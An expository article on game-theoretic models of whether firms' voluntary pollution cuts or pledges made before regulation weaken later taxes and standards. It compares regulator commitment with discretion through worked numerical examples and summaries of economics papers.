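# Do voluntary commitments made before regulation weaken the rules that follow? Models in which firm and regulator move in turn

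## The game between firm and regulator, and what a weaker rule means

Firms sometimes reduce the harm they cause before any law requires it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) gives the example of seventeen toxic chemicals whose release American law did not limit. Total releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett attribute the fall to a growing threat of regulation, which they could measure only indirectly, through membership of conservation groups. Firms have taken similar steps in areas other than pollution. In 1995 six large Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, hoping to prevent legal restrictions, and a technical director at the American home appliance makers' association said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government."

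Since the 1990s economists have studied such cases as a game in which a firm and a regulator move in turn. Here, a voluntary action is a costly reduction of harm that a firm makes before any rule requires it. A pledge is a public promise of voluntary action, which the firm may or may not keep. The worry behind much of this work is that officials will write a weaker rule, or none, if a firm has already solved part of the problem. Whether officials do this is a separate question from whether the public is worse off when they do.

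### Why a firm would act early

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, divide the explanations for self-regulation into market and political motives. The market motives are that customers may pay more for clean products, and that staff and investors may prefer a company with a good record. The political motive is that the firm expects a rule and hopes a cheaper step of its own will stop or weaken it.

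Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists behind the 1998 paper, argued in the magazine Regulation (2003) that the market motives are modest. He described an environmental group that worked with Dow Chemical on one plant in Michigan, cutting its toxic emissions by 37 percent and saving the company $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and all declined. This is thin evidence by itself, since a company may have many reasons to keep campaigners out of its plants, but it suggests that savings alone will not persuade most firms to cooperate.

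The political models leave out cuts that pay for themselves. Fleckinger and Glachant assume the firm has already made these, so each further cut costs money, and the firm makes it only if the alternative costs more. Lyon adds that a firm acting voluntarily can choose its own technology, and that both sides save the expense of a political fight. Early action can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it, and Lyon also describes a firm that wanted a stricter one. In 1988 DuPont, which led in substitutes for ozone-damaging refrigerants, volunteered to stop making the old ones, and many observers credited it with the tighter international limits that followed.

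### Rules, commitment and the order of moves

The regulator is whichever public body makes the rule. It has two main instruments, a corrective tax and a standard. A corrective tax is a charge on a harmful activity, set equal to the harm the activity does to others. If each tonne of a pollutant does damage worth 10, the firm pays 10 a tonne. A standard is a legal limit on harm, or a legal minimum of safety or quality.

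Models disagree mostly because they assume different move orders, meaning which side fixes its choice before the other acts. Under regulator commitment, the regulator sets the rule before the firm acts and keeps to it. Under regulator discretion, it sees what the firm has done and then sets whatever rule looks best. The order depends on when a choice becomes final, so a regulator that announces a rule in January but can still rewrite it after the firm builds its plant in June moves last.

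To predict what the two sides will do, economists look for an equilibrium. A strategy is a full plan that covers a player's reply to every move the other might make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* roughly defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. When players move in turn, this test is too weak, because it can accept a plan that includes a threat the player would never carry out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a monopolist who threatens a price war against any newcomer. Once a newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns 50 by sharing the market and nothing by fighting, so it shares. A newcomer who can work this out ignores the threat.

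A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. A subgame is, loosely, any part of the game that begins at a point where everyone knows what has happened so far and runs to the end. The usual way to find such an equilibrium is backward induction, which first works out the last mover's best choice in each situation that player could face, then the previous player's best choice given those answers. The last mover ignores money already spent, because no later choice can recover it.

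### A rule that costs 5 and a harm of 7

In an invented example, a firm's activity does harm of 7 to other people. A rule would remove all of this harm and cost the firm 5. Before the regulator decides, the firm can spend 1 on a voluntary measure that it cannot undo. If the regulator still imposes the rule, the firm pays the full 5 as well, because the measure does not help it comply. The regulator wants to minimize society's cost, which is the firm's spending plus the remaining harm.

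The measure comes in two versions. A deep cut leaves harm of 3, and a shallow cut leaves harm of 4.5.

| What happens | Firm's spending | Harm left | Society's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary action, no rule | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| No voluntary action, rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deep cut, no rule | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Deep cut, rule | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Shallow cut, no rule | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Shallow cut, rule | 6 | 0 | 6 |

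In the first case, the regulator has discretion and moves last. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator makes the rule, because it costs 5 and the harm is 7. If the firm has made the deep cut, the remaining harm is only 3, so the regulator makes no rule. The firm anticipates this and makes the cut, paying 1 instead of 5. Society's cost falls from 5 to 4, which is the firm's 1 plus the remaining harm of 3.

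With the shallow cut, the regulator compares a cost of 5 if it makes a rule with 4.5 if it doesn't, and again chooses not to. The firm again pays 1 instead of 5. But society's total cost is now 5.5, more than the 5 it would have borne if the firm had done nothing. The regulator has made no error at its turn, because the firm has already spent its 1 and a rule would bring the total to 6.

A regulator that had committed to the rule in advance would get 5 in both versions. The firm would know that the rule was coming whatever it did, so it would not waste 1 on a cut as well. Society therefore loses 1 from commitment in the deep case and gains 0.5 in the shallow one. Merely announcing the rule would not have the same effect, because after either cut the regulator would rather not go through with it. "Do nothing, because the regulator will make the rule regardless" is therefore a Nash equilibrium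 but not subgame perfect, and the monopolist's price war fails for the same reason. Rasmusen advises modellers to write a real commitment into the game as an earlier move, such as a statute that officials have no power to waive.

In general, the regulator drops the rule whenever the harm left after the early measure, *h*, is below the cost of the rule, *R*. Society gains only if *h* plus the cost of the early measure, *c*, is below *R*. With *R* at 5 and *c* at 1, early action benefits society if it leaves harm below 4, but if it leaves harm between 4 and 5, it stops the rule and makes society worse off. The firm's accounts look the same in both ranges. If deeper cuts in harm cost more, the firm will choose the smallest cut that still stops the rule, which puts it in the worse range.

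This result depends on the assumption that the early spending is useless once the rule arrives. Suppose instead that it counts in full, as with a filter that the later standard would accept. The rule then costs 4 more after either cut. The regulator still leaves the deep cut alone, since 3 is less than 4, but it now imposes the rule after the shallow cut, since 4.5 is more than 4, and society's cost is 5. Early action can no longer make things worse. Maxwell and colleagues make this assumption in their model, where voluntary and mandatory pollution control add up to one total whose cost does not depend on who ordered it. The assumption bears on their favorable conclusions about welfare.

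### Four outcomes under one name

When critics of early action say that it weakens the rules that follow, they may mean any of four things. In two of them, the regulator still makes a rule, but a laxer one than it would have made without the voluntary action. The word "weakening" is best kept for these. In the other two, the voluntary action forestalls a rule, either making it less likely or stopping it altogether. Economists usually call this preemption, which to American lawyers means federal law overriding state law.

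*A lower tax rate.* Say each unit that a factory produces does harm of 10, so that the corrective tax on output is 10 a unit. The factory fits cleaner equipment and harm drops to 6 a unit. The corrective tax is now 6. The rate has fallen by two fifths, and the firm still pays for all the harm it does. (Firms can exploit this link between equipment and rate, and how far they can do so depends on the move order.)

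Maxwell and colleagues treat the standard as the outcome of a lobbying contest between consumers and firms. If firms have already cut pollution, consumers gain less from pressing for more and firms lose more by giving way, so the law requires a smaller further cut. Assuming that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works, the mandatory cut shrinks by less than the voluntary cut grows. As an invented example, suppose the law would require a cut of 60 without early action, but only a further 40 after a voluntary cut of 30. Someone who reads only the statute would see a weaker rule, even though the total cut has risen from 60 to 70.

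A voluntary cut can make a rule less likely. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator has a fixed proposal that the legislature may or may not pass. The regulator can raise the odds by putting effort into gathering evidence and making its case. After a voluntary cut there is less to gain from a law, so the regulator puts in less effort and the odds drop. Expected harm can rise or fall as a result. Suppose harm is 10 without a law and zero with one, and the voluntary cut lowers the 10 to 6. If the chance of a law falls from 60 to 40 percent, expected harm falls from 4 to 3.6, but if the chance falls to 30 percent, expected harm rises to 4.2.

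*No rule at all* is the outcome in the game with the harm of 7, where it was good after the deep cut and bad after the shallow one. It is neither in a variant by Fleckinger and Glachant, where the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes. The firm then cuts just enough to make the regulator indifferent between legislating and not legislating. No law follows, and welfare is the same as it would have been with one.

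Welfare here means benefits to everyone minus all costs, including the firm's costs and the cost of making the rule. It can therefore rise even when harm rises, if the savings are large enough. In the small game, the rule leaves no harm and the deep cut leaves 3, but society is better off with the deep cut because removing the last 3 would have cost 5.

### Weaker than what?

Two baselines are commonly used to judge whether a rule is weaker. One is the rule that the same regulator would have made if the firm had taken no voluntary action. The other is the rule that a regulator would have made if it had committed to one before the firm acted. The same rule can be weaker than one baseline and stronger than the other.

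With the deep cut, for example, the firm forestalled a rule in the sense that the regulator would have imposed one had the firm done nothing. But suppose the regulator had made a cleverer commitment than the blunt one above, fixing in advance that the rule will apply unless harm falls below 4. The firm would then make the deep cut, no rule would apply, and society's cost would be 4. A regulator with discretion loses nothing by this comparison, since it gets the same cut and also imposes no rule. It does lose if the firm makes the shallow cut, which leaves society with a cost of 5.5. That cut would not have met the threshold, so the committed regulator would have imposed the rule, at a cost of 5. A claim about commitment therefore has to specify what the regulator committed to.

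People also compare the outcome with an ideal rule, which is a much stricter test. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying produces weaker pollution rules than would be best for society, and that voluntary action may leave pollution control even further from that ideal. They also find that, under the same assumption about lobbying as before, firms and consumers are both better off than they would have been after a lobbying fight, once the cost of the fight is counted. Both findings come from the same model, so an advocate who quotes only one can make early action look entirely harmful or entirely beneficial.

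### Who sets the target, and who can go back on it

Voluntary action also varies in how much the government is involved. In unilateral action, a firm or a whole industry picks its own target and the regulator promises nothing in return. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American chemical makers' association created a program called Responsible Care and required every member to join. The program was still unilateral because the government remained free to legislate at any time.

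A negotiated agreement is a bargain. The European Commission, for example, agreed targets for the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars with the European, Japanese and Korean carmakers' associations. Fleckinger and Glachant distinguish such agreements from unilateral action by the regulator's commitment not to impose further rules. A law is then part of what the public gives up for the target, and an early unilateral cut can reduce what the regulator gets in return.

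In a government-run voluntary program, officials set the goals and invite firms to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency listed 62 of these programs in June 2008. One of the earliest, announced in 1991, asked firms to cut those same seventeen toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, against a 1988 baseline, with no penalty for staying out or falling short. Lyon argues in Regulation that such programs tend to appear where the threat of a law is weak. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, dropped them by June after political resistance, and later that year presented a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programs. The taxes had already failed when that plan came out, so its voluntary programs did not stop them. Lyon does think such programs can do a subtler harm, because an industry that expects a friendly program if a bill fails has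 more reason to fight the bill.

The outcome also depends on whether the firm can undo its voluntary step. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary control is binding and name ways to make it so: the firm builds the cleaner process into its plant, sells an environmental group the legal right to dictate its methods, or ties its brand to the improvement through advertising. The small game needs this assumption too. Suppose the firm only pledges the deep cut and can drop it once the regulator has decided against a rule. The firm then moves last, so it drops the cut and saves 1, and harm goes back to 7. A regulator who anticipates this compares 5 with 7 and makes the rule, so the pledge changes nothing. If the regulator instead treats the pledge as a cut already made, it ends up with a cost of 7, the worst figure in the table.

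A pledge that the firm can revoke, as AI developers can revoke theirs, is worth more if the regulator can still impose the rule later. A firm that knows a broken promise will bring the rule at once compares 1 with 5 and keeps its word. Lyon makes a similar argument that the public is unlikely to lose from industry self-regulation, because activists who hold back save their political resources and can use them later if the industry disappoints. This works only if somebody notices the broken promise and a law can pass soon enough to matter. If a law takes years to pass, the firm can break its promise and pay nothing until then, while other people bear the harm of 7.

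## Move order with a corrective tax

In the game with the harm of 7, the regulator could only impose the rule or drop it. With a corrective tax it can choose any rate, so voluntary action can lower the rate without preventing the tax. A firm that knows this may change how much it does before the tax is set. Economists disagree about whether it will do too much or too little, and about whether the public is worse off as a result. Their answers depend on the move order and on what they assume about the damage and the market.

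### Twelve units of pollution

In another invented example, a factory emits 12 units of pollution. It can cut some early, before the regulator sets an emissions tax, and more later. Cutting *a* units early costs *a*²/2 and cutting *b* units later costs *b*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before, about *a* for an early unit and about *b* for a later one. The remaining emissions are *E* = 12 − *a* − *b*, and they do *E*²/2 of damage. One more unit of emissions therefore adds about *E* of damage. Economists call this the marginal damage, and the corrective tax per unit equals it.

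Suppose the regulator commits to a tax before the firm acts. The firm cuts emissions until one more unit would cost as much as the tax it saves, so *a* and *b* both equal the tax. With a tax of 4, the firm cuts 4 units early and 4 later. This leaves 4 units of emissions, at which the marginal damage equals the tax. The social cost is 24, made up of 8 for each cut and 8 for the damage, and no other combination of cuts would cost less. The firm also pays 16 in tax, but the public receives this money, so it is not a cost to society.

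A regulator with discretion sets the tax after seeing the early cut, *a*. It chooses the tax at which the last unit of later cutting costs as much as the harm it prevents, so the firm cuts half of its remaining emissions. The tax is then (12 − *a*)/2. If the firm made no early cut, the tax is 6 and the social cost is 36.

The firm can also work out this formula, so it knows that each unit of early action lowers the tax by 0.5. Suppose it has already cut 4 units and is considering another. The extra unit costs about 4. It saves 4 in tax on that unit, and about 2 more because the rate drops by 0.5 on the 4 units the firm still emits. The firm therefore keeps cutting until *a* is 1.5 times the tax, which happens when *a* is about 5.14. In each row of the table, the later cut and the remaining emissions are both equal to the tax.

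| What happens | Early cut | Tax rate | Firm's cost, with tax | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator commits first | 4 | 4 | 32 | 24 |
| Firm does nothing early, regulator has discretion | 0 | 6 | 54 | 36 |
| Firm moves first and aims to lower the tax | 5.14 | 3.43 | 30.86 | 24.98 |

The tax of 3.43 is weaker than both baselines, the 6 after inaction and the 4 under commitment. Emissions are also lowest in this case, and the tax is lower because the firm took more early action than was optimal. Its last unit of early action cost 5.14 and prevented only 3.43 of harm. This overspending leaves society worse off by 0.98 than under commitment. The firm gains 1.14, while the public loses 2.12 because tax receipts fall by 4.24 and damage falls by only half as much. Society is still better off by about 11 than if the firm did nothing early.

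The result is specific to a tax. Under an emissions cap, the same firm would hold back on cutting emissions early to get a looser cap.

This result also depends on the firm being large. Suppose several equal firms divide the 12 units and the costs among them, and the regulator sets one tax for all. A firm that cuts early lowers the rate for everyone but saves tax only on its own emissions. With two firms, the early cuts add up to 4.62 and the tax is 3.69. With ten, the figures are 4.13 and 3.93, and the social cost is only about 0.01 above the minimum. Kennedy and Laplante (*Environmental policy and time consistency*, 2000) find the same pattern when firms decide whether to adopt a cleaner technology. If marginal damage rises with emissions, the regulator has to change the tax after firms adopt the technology. Adoption is then efficient in an industry with many firms and excessive in one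 with few.

### When the rate stays put

The tax fell in the example because marginal damage falls as emissions fall. Suppose instead that each unit emitted does harm of 4, however many units there are. The corrective tax is then 4 whatever the firm has done. A firm that does nothing early cuts 4 units later and pays 32 in tax on the other 8. If it also cuts 4 units early, at a cost of 8, its tax bill falls to 16. The firm gains by acting early and can't influence the tax rate, so it makes the efficient early cut. Kennedy and Laplante confirm that, with damage of this kind, the best tax before firms adopt a technology is still the best tax afterwards.

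This holds for a tax on emissions and a price-taking firm, one that cannot influence the market price of its product. A tax on output behaves differently. In the earlier example, cleaner equipment brought the factory's output tax down from 10 to 6 a unit. Suppose the harm comes from a chemical that does harm of 1 per kilogram, and the equipment cut the amount released with each unit from 10 kilograms to 6. A tax on the chemical stays at 1 a kilogram, while the factory's bill for each unit of output drops from 10 to 6. The firm pays the same under both taxes, but only the output tax looks weaker, because its rate has fallen.

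With an output tax, the lower rate is the firm's only reward for cleaning up. If the regulator had committed to keeping the tax at 10 per unit of output, the factory would have paid 10 with or without the new equipment and would have had no reason to buy it. A regulator that can revise the rate lowers it by 4, which is exactly the harm per unit that the equipment prevents. So one can infer little from a lower rate without also knowing what is taxed and how much harm remains.

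### A polluter with market power

A monopolist restricts output to keep its price up, so it produces too little even without a tax, and a tax on emissions makes it produce even less. A regulator whose only instrument is the tax must balance reducing pollution against worsening this underproduction, and usually sets the rate below marginal damage.

*Does Government Precommitment Promote Environmental Innovation?* (Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 1998) models such a firm. If the government does not commit to a tax in advance, the monopolist first chooses how far to clean up its technology, the government then sets the emission tax, and the monopolist then chooses its output. Every unit of emissions does the same harm, *d*. Each unit of output causes emissions of *v* with the old technology and *v* − *w* after a clean-up of size *w*. The price falls by 1 with each extra unit sold, and *A* is the gap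 between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of making a unit.

The best output for society is *A* − *d*(*v* − *w*), where another unit is worth just what it costs to make plus the harm it does. A monopolist facing a tax of *t* produces half of *A* − *t*(*v* − *w*). The government sets the tax that makes the two equal, which is *t* = 2*d* − *A*/(*v* − *w*). As the clean-up grows, *v* − *w* shrinks and the tax falls, even though marginal damage is constant. Society wants more of a cleaner product, so the government lowers the tax to get the monopolist to supply it. If the clean-up goes far enough, the tax becomes a subsidy.

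As an invented example, let *A* be 12, *v* be 1 and *d* be 10, and let a clean-up of size *w* cost 200*w*². If the firm does nothing, the tax is 8 and output is 2. The firm profits most from a clean-up of 0.2, which lowers the tax to 5 and raises output to 4. The table compares this outcome with the one under the best tax the government could have committed to.

| | Government commits first | Firm moves first |
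|---|---|---|
| Tax per unit of emissions | about 7.35 | 5 |
| Clean-up per unit of output | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Output | 2.5 | 4 |
| Total emissions | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Firm's profit | 5.8 | 8 |
| Welfare | 2.6 | 0 |

The firm cleans up about four times as much, but total emissions still rise because it sells more under the lower tax. Buyers and the firm both gain, though by less than the combined added damage and lost tax revenue. Petrakis and Xepapadeas compared the two regimes over a grid of values and found that clean-up and profit were always higher without commitment, and welfare was always lower. In some cases welfare was negative, so society would have been better off without the product.

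They questioned how general this was, suggesting in a footnote that the strong welfare result "most probably" came from assuming constant marginal damage. Their later paper, *To Commit or Not to Commit* (2001), supports this. It again covers a monopolist, but marginal damage now rises with emissions, and the firm uses equipment, such as a filter, that removes pollution after production. Discretion again generally leads to lower taxes, more abatement and higher profits, but this time it also leads to higher welfare.

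Moner-Colonques and Rubio (2015) give a numerical example of this later model in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy*. If the regulator commits to a tax, it sets the tax at 41.70, the firm abates 16.68 units, and welfare reaches 93.61 percent of its maximum. If the firm moves first, it abates 20.82 units, the tax is 30.62, and welfare reaches 98.74 percent. Their figures imply that output rises from about 28 units to about 34, compared with an ideal of about 37.

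The firm has the same motive as in the 12-unit example, where commitment already gave the best possible outcome and anything the firm did to move the tax made matters worse. Here, though, the committed regulator has to keep the tax high to get enough abatement, and the high tax reduces output that was already too low. When the firm abates more to lower its tax, both abatement and output move closer to the ideal. Emissions rise slightly, from 11.5 units to about 12.9, but the extra output is worth more than the added harm.

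The two papers by Petrakis and Xepapadeas differ in both the clean-up technology and the damage curve, so comparing them does not show which difference reverses the ranking. Moner-Colonques and Rubio report that in another paper, from 2003, Petrakis and Xepapadeas again assumed rising marginal damage and got the favorable result with both technologies. This suggests that the damage curve reverses the ranking, although the firm in that model could also move abroad.

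Whether the tax rate can change depends on the technology. If marginal damage is constant and the monopolist uses a filter, each extra unit of output adds the same harm no matter how much pollution the filter removes. The government's output target therefore does not change, and neither does the tax.

A government may also set a tax below marginal damage to protect its exporters. In Conrad's (1999) *Voluntary Environmental Agreements, Emission Taxes and International Trade*, a government that moves first does this to help its firms compete with foreign rivals. If the firms move first and commit to abating and producing less, the government then sets a tax equal to marginal damage. Conrad still describes the firms' reward as milder policy, which is possible because less harm remains to be taxed.

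### Sharing the benefit with rivals

Because a lower tax helps every firm that pays it, Petrakis and Xepapadeas expected in 1998 that firms with rivals would overinvest less than a monopolist, unless the whole industry joined in a common research venture. In their 2001 paper, the monopoly results carry over to an industry with a few firms. With enough firms, these results can reverse, so that taxes are lower and abatement and welfare are higher when the government commits. The two regimes converge as the number of firms grows without limit.

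Basak, Petrakis and Xepapadeas (2025), in *Welfare Enhancing Time Consistent Environmental Policies in fixed-numbers and free-entry Oligopolies*, find the same split between concentrated and less concentrated markets. When they also let new firms enter, discretion attracts more entrants, but under some conditions it still leads to more innovation and higher welfare.

Agliardi and Lambertini (2024), in *To Abate, or Not to Abate?*, point out that a firm may prefer to let its rival move first. The rival then pays for the abatement that brings the tax down, and the firm that waited sells more because the tax is lower. They raise this only as a possibility. In their own model, two firms decide at the same time whether to invest in abatement and then how much. The regulator then sets the tax, and finally the firms choose their output.

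When one firm waits, the other invests more than it would if both invested, but waiting is attractive only in some cases. In the cases that Agliardi and Lambertini computed, both firms invest once emissions per unit of output exceed a certain threshold, which is lower with five firms than with two. Profits and welfare are then higher, and damage lower, than if neither had invested. These results show that voluntary action under discretion can benefit everyone, but they don't show whether a committed tax would have done better, because the baseline is an industry that does no abatement.

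### Models in which the firm does less

Martín-Herrán and Rubio (2016), in *The Strategic Use of Abatement by a Polluting Monopoly*, reach the opposite conclusion about abatement. They start from the 2001 monopoly model but let damage depend on the accumulated stock of pollution. Without commitment, the regulator and the monopolist choose the tax and abatement simultaneously at each moment, and the monopolist then chooses its output. The tax and abatement are both lower than when the regulator moves first, and the stock of pollution eventually settles at a higher level.

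In this model, the regulator's best tax rate for any given stock doesn't depend on how much the firm abates at that moment, so the firm can't influence the tax and would gain nothing by moving first. Move order matters only because it changes what the regulator takes into account. A regulator that moves first knows that a higher tax will increase abatement. One that moves at the same time as the firm has to take abatement as given, so it can mainly influence output, which a monopolist already keeps too low. It therefore sets a lower tax, and the firm, expecting this, abates less.

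Martín-Herrán and Rubio prove that welfare falls when there is no pollution at the start, and a numerical example suggests that it also falls when there is some. The loss almost disappears if abatement is very expensive. Simultaneous choice does no harm by itself, as the 12-unit example shows. With simultaneous choice, the firm there makes an early cut equal to the tax it expects, and the regulator sets the tax to suit the early cut it expects. Both expectations are correct only if the cut and the tax are both 4, which gives the minimum social cost of 24.

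In Dijkstra (2002), *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy*, the firm again wants a lower tax, but it invests less to get one. The investment here is extra capacity, which increases pollution, whereas in the other models it is clean-up. If marginal damage rises with output, a firm that expands faces a higher tax on every unit it makes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that producing *q* units does damage of *q*²/2, and that another unit is worth 12 − *q* to the firm, or 16 − *q* if it builds a new plant. Without the plant, the corrective tax is 6 per unit and the firm produces 6 units. With the plant, the tax is 8 per unit and the firm produces 8. The plant adds 42 to the firm's earnings before tax and 14 to the damage, so society gains if the plant costs less than 28. But the firm's tax bill rises by 28, from 36 to 64, so it will build only if the plant costs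 less than 14. If the plant costs 20, the firm does not build it, although society would have gained 8. The firm would have built it if the regulator had committed to a tax of 8 per unit. Dijkstra notes that the problem disappears if marginal damage is constant, because the firm then has no influence over the tax rate.

Firms may also limit voluntary action because they distrust the government. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, consider a government that announces a high carbon tax to encourage investment and is then tempted to lower it for cheaper energy, redistribution or votes. Firms that foresee this invest less. In the 12-unit example, a firm that expected the tax to end up at 2 whatever it did would cut only 2 units early. A tax cut may therefore follow either weak or strong voluntary action, and its timing alone does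 not show which.

### When discretion does better

Amacher and Malik (2002), in *Pollution Taxes When Firms Choose Technologies*, find a reason unrelated to monopoly for letting the firm move first. Most models let the firm clean up by any amount, but real firms often have to choose between a few technologies, such as adding treatment equipment to an old process or replacing the process. Amacher and Malik mention Swedish paper mills that adopted chlorine-free bleaching because they expected a tax on chlorine emissions, which came two years later.

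Suppose the factory with 12 units of pollution has two ways to cut them, and does nothing before choosing between them. With add-on equipment, cutting *b* units costs *b*²/2. A new process has a fixed cost of 10, but cutting *b* units then costs only *b*²/4. The damage is *E*²/2 as before. The lowest total cost to society, including the damage, is 34, which the factory reaches by using the new process to cut 8 units. With the add-on equipment, the lowest total is 36.

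With the new process in place, the corrective tax is 4. But if the regulator commits to a tax of 4 in advance, the firm will choose the add-on equipment, because it costs 40 including tax and the new process costs 42. The firm then cuts only 4 units, and the social cost is 40. To make the firm choose the new process, the regulator has to set a tax just above 4.47. Emissions then drop from about 7.5 units to about 3.1, and no single rate can achieve a level in between. The lowest social cost the regulator can achieve by committing to one rate is about 34.67.

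When the firm moves first, it knows that the regulator will set a tax of 6 if it installs the add-on equipment and 4 if it installs the new process. Its total costs would be 54 with the equipment and 42 with the new process. The firm chooses the new process because of the lower tax, and society gets the best outcome, at 34.

*Environmental taxation* (2022) studies a similar choice of technology over two periods and finds that welfare is higher when the regulator commits to the tax for both periods. In the alternative it considers, however, the firm chooses its technology without knowing the second tax. The advantage of discretion in the example above depends on the firm knowing how the tax will respond to its choice.

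According to Dijkstra, discretion can beat commitment only if commitment falls short of the best possible outcome and the firm can influence the later tax. The original 12-unit example fails the first condition because a committed tax of 4 achieves the minimum cost. An industry of very small firms fails the second, so a regulator could commit to the tax it would have chosen later and do at least as well. Monopoly and a choice between a few technologies can satisfy both conditions, though commitment sometimes still does better.

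A conditional commitment can remove the advantage of discretion, as the threshold did in the game with the harm of 7. If the regulator announced in advance a tax of 4 for a factory with the new process and 6 for one without it, the firm would make the same choice as when it moved first. Dijkstra makes this point about the new plant, where threatening a very high tax after the wrong decision would always lead the firm to make the right one. To set such a schedule, the regulator must know beforehand which technologies the firm could choose and what each would cost, while a regulator that waits only has to assess the one the firm has installed.

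## Move order with a standard

A large firm that expects a tax may cut pollution early by more than is best for society, because the extra cuts lower the tax rate. If the regulator uses a standard instead, the same firm has reason to cut too little.

### The factory under a cap

In the example with 12 units of pollution, the regulator could set a cap instead of a tax. The cap would be a legal limit on the emissions that remain after the early and later cuts. The costs and the damage would stay the same, but the firm would no longer pay for the emissions the cap allows.

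If the regulator commits to a cap of 4 before the firm acts, the firm has to cut 8 units in all. The cheapest plan is to cut 4 early and 4 later, at a social cost of 24, just as with a committed tax of 4.

A regulator with discretion observes the early cut, *a*, and sets the cap at (12 − *a*)/2, the same formula as for the tax. The firm must then halve its remaining emissions, and each unit it cuts early tightens the cap by half a unit. An early unit therefore saves only half a unit of later cutting, whereas under a fixed cap it would save a full unit. The firm stops cutting early when an early unit costs half as much as a later one, at an early cut of 2.4 and a later cut of 4.8. In each row of the table, the later cut equals the cap.

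| What happens | Early cut | Cap | Firm's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator commits first | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Firm does nothing early, regulator has discretion | 0 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Firm moves first and aims to loosen the cap | 2.4 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 25.92 |

Compared with commitment, the firm saves 1.6 and the public bears 3.52 more damage. Society loses 1.92, about twice what it lost when the firm cut too much to lower its tax.

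Whether the regulator uses a cap or a tax, it wants total emissions to be lower if the firm has cut some pollution early than if the firm has done nothing. With a cap, the regulator allows less pollution, which means more work for the firm. With a tax, lower emissions lead it to set a lower rate, which saves the firm money. Because early cuts lead the regulator to demand more under a cap, the firm holds back, a response economists call the ratchet effect.

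The ratchet is worst when each unit emitted does the same harm, say 4, however many units there are. A regulator with discretion then wants 4 units of later cutting whatever the firm has done, so it sets the cap at 8 − *a*. Each unit cut early tightens the cap by a full unit without reducing the later cutting the firm must do, so the firm makes no early cut. The social cost is 40, compared with 32 under a committed cap of 4. With a tax, the same assumption fixed the rate at 4 and led the firm to make the efficient early cut.

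Several equal firms sharing the 12 units would hold back less on early cuts, because each firm's early cut has only a small effect on its own limit. With two firms, early cuts total 3.27 and total emissions are 4.36. With ten, the figures are 3.86 and 4.07, close to the efficient outcome.

### Remaining harm or further effort

Early action leads the regulator to set a stricter limit on emissions but leaves the firm with less still to cut, so whether it weakens the cap depends on which of the two is measured. If the firm had done nothing early, the regulator would have limited emissions to 6, which would have required a cut of 6. After the early cut of 2.4, the regulator limits emissions to 4.8, which requires a further cut of 4.8.

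Both answers reverse when the baseline is a regulator that commits in advance. That regulator would have capped emissions at 4 and left the firm 4 units to cut later. The cap of 4.8 allows more pollution and still leaves the firm more to cut later, because the firm has put off cuts it would otherwise have made early.

Laws sometimes state their demands as a percentage of current emissions. In this example, the demand would be 50 percent in every row of the table, so the laws would read the same. A regulator gains nothing by committing in advance to halve current emissions, since it would do the same with discretion. To remove the ratchet, it has to measure cuts from a level that the firm can no longer change. The American program on seventeen toxic chemicals used 1988 as its baseline, so cuts firms had made between then and the program's start still counted.

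### One monopolist, two instruments

Moner-Colonques and Rubio analyse a cap using the same monopolist as in their tax calculations. Its price is 100 minus its output. Each unit of output costs 2 to make and creates one unit of pollution. A filter that removes *w* units of pollution costs 1.25*w*², and the damage is 2.5 times the square of the remaining emissions. The regulator can use a tax or a cap, but not both.

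If the regulator commits, welfare is the same under a cap as under a tax. A cap of 11.47 has the same effect as the tax of 41.70.

Under discretion, the regulator's best cap is (98 − *w*)/6, so each unit the firm filters tightens the cap by a sixth of a unit. The firm's output equals the cap plus whatever it filters, so filtering one more unit lets it sell only five sixths of a unit more, compared with a full unit under a fixed cap. Filtering is therefore worth less to the firm, which filters 14 units and gets a cap of 14.

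| | Filtered | Emissions | Output | Welfare, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, either instrument | 16.68 | 11.47 | 28.15 | 93.61 |
| Discretion, cap | 14.00 | 14.00 | 28.00 | 89.79 |
| Discretion, tax | 20.82 | 12.87 | 33.69 | 98.74 |

Discretion produces both the best outcome, under a tax, and the worst, under a cap. In each case the firm moves first to get a laxer rule, but it has to filter more to lower the tax and less to loosen the cap. The lower tax also suits the regulator, because the monopolist then produces more, while the looser cap increases pollution and hardly changes output. By the paper's figures, damage rises by about 161 and profit by only 97 when the regulator can no longer commit to a cap.

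Moner-Colonques and Rubio prove this ranking for their model in general, provided marginal damage rises steeply enough for the firm to filter at all. The looser cap may slightly raise or lower output, depending on the parameter values, but welfare falls either way.

With constant marginal damage, discretion yields lower welfare than commitment under both a tax and a cap. In an example where each unit emitted does harm of 60, a committed regulator gets 92.23 percent of maximum welfare with either instrument. Under discretion with a cap, the monopolist filters nothing, just like the factory facing constant harm, and welfare is about half of its maximum. Under discretion with a tax, welfare is 79.96 percent of its maximum. The firm can't influence the tax in this case, but a regulator that sets it afterwards chooses 22 instead of 45.38, because it no longer takes into account that a higher tax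 would have encouraged filtering.

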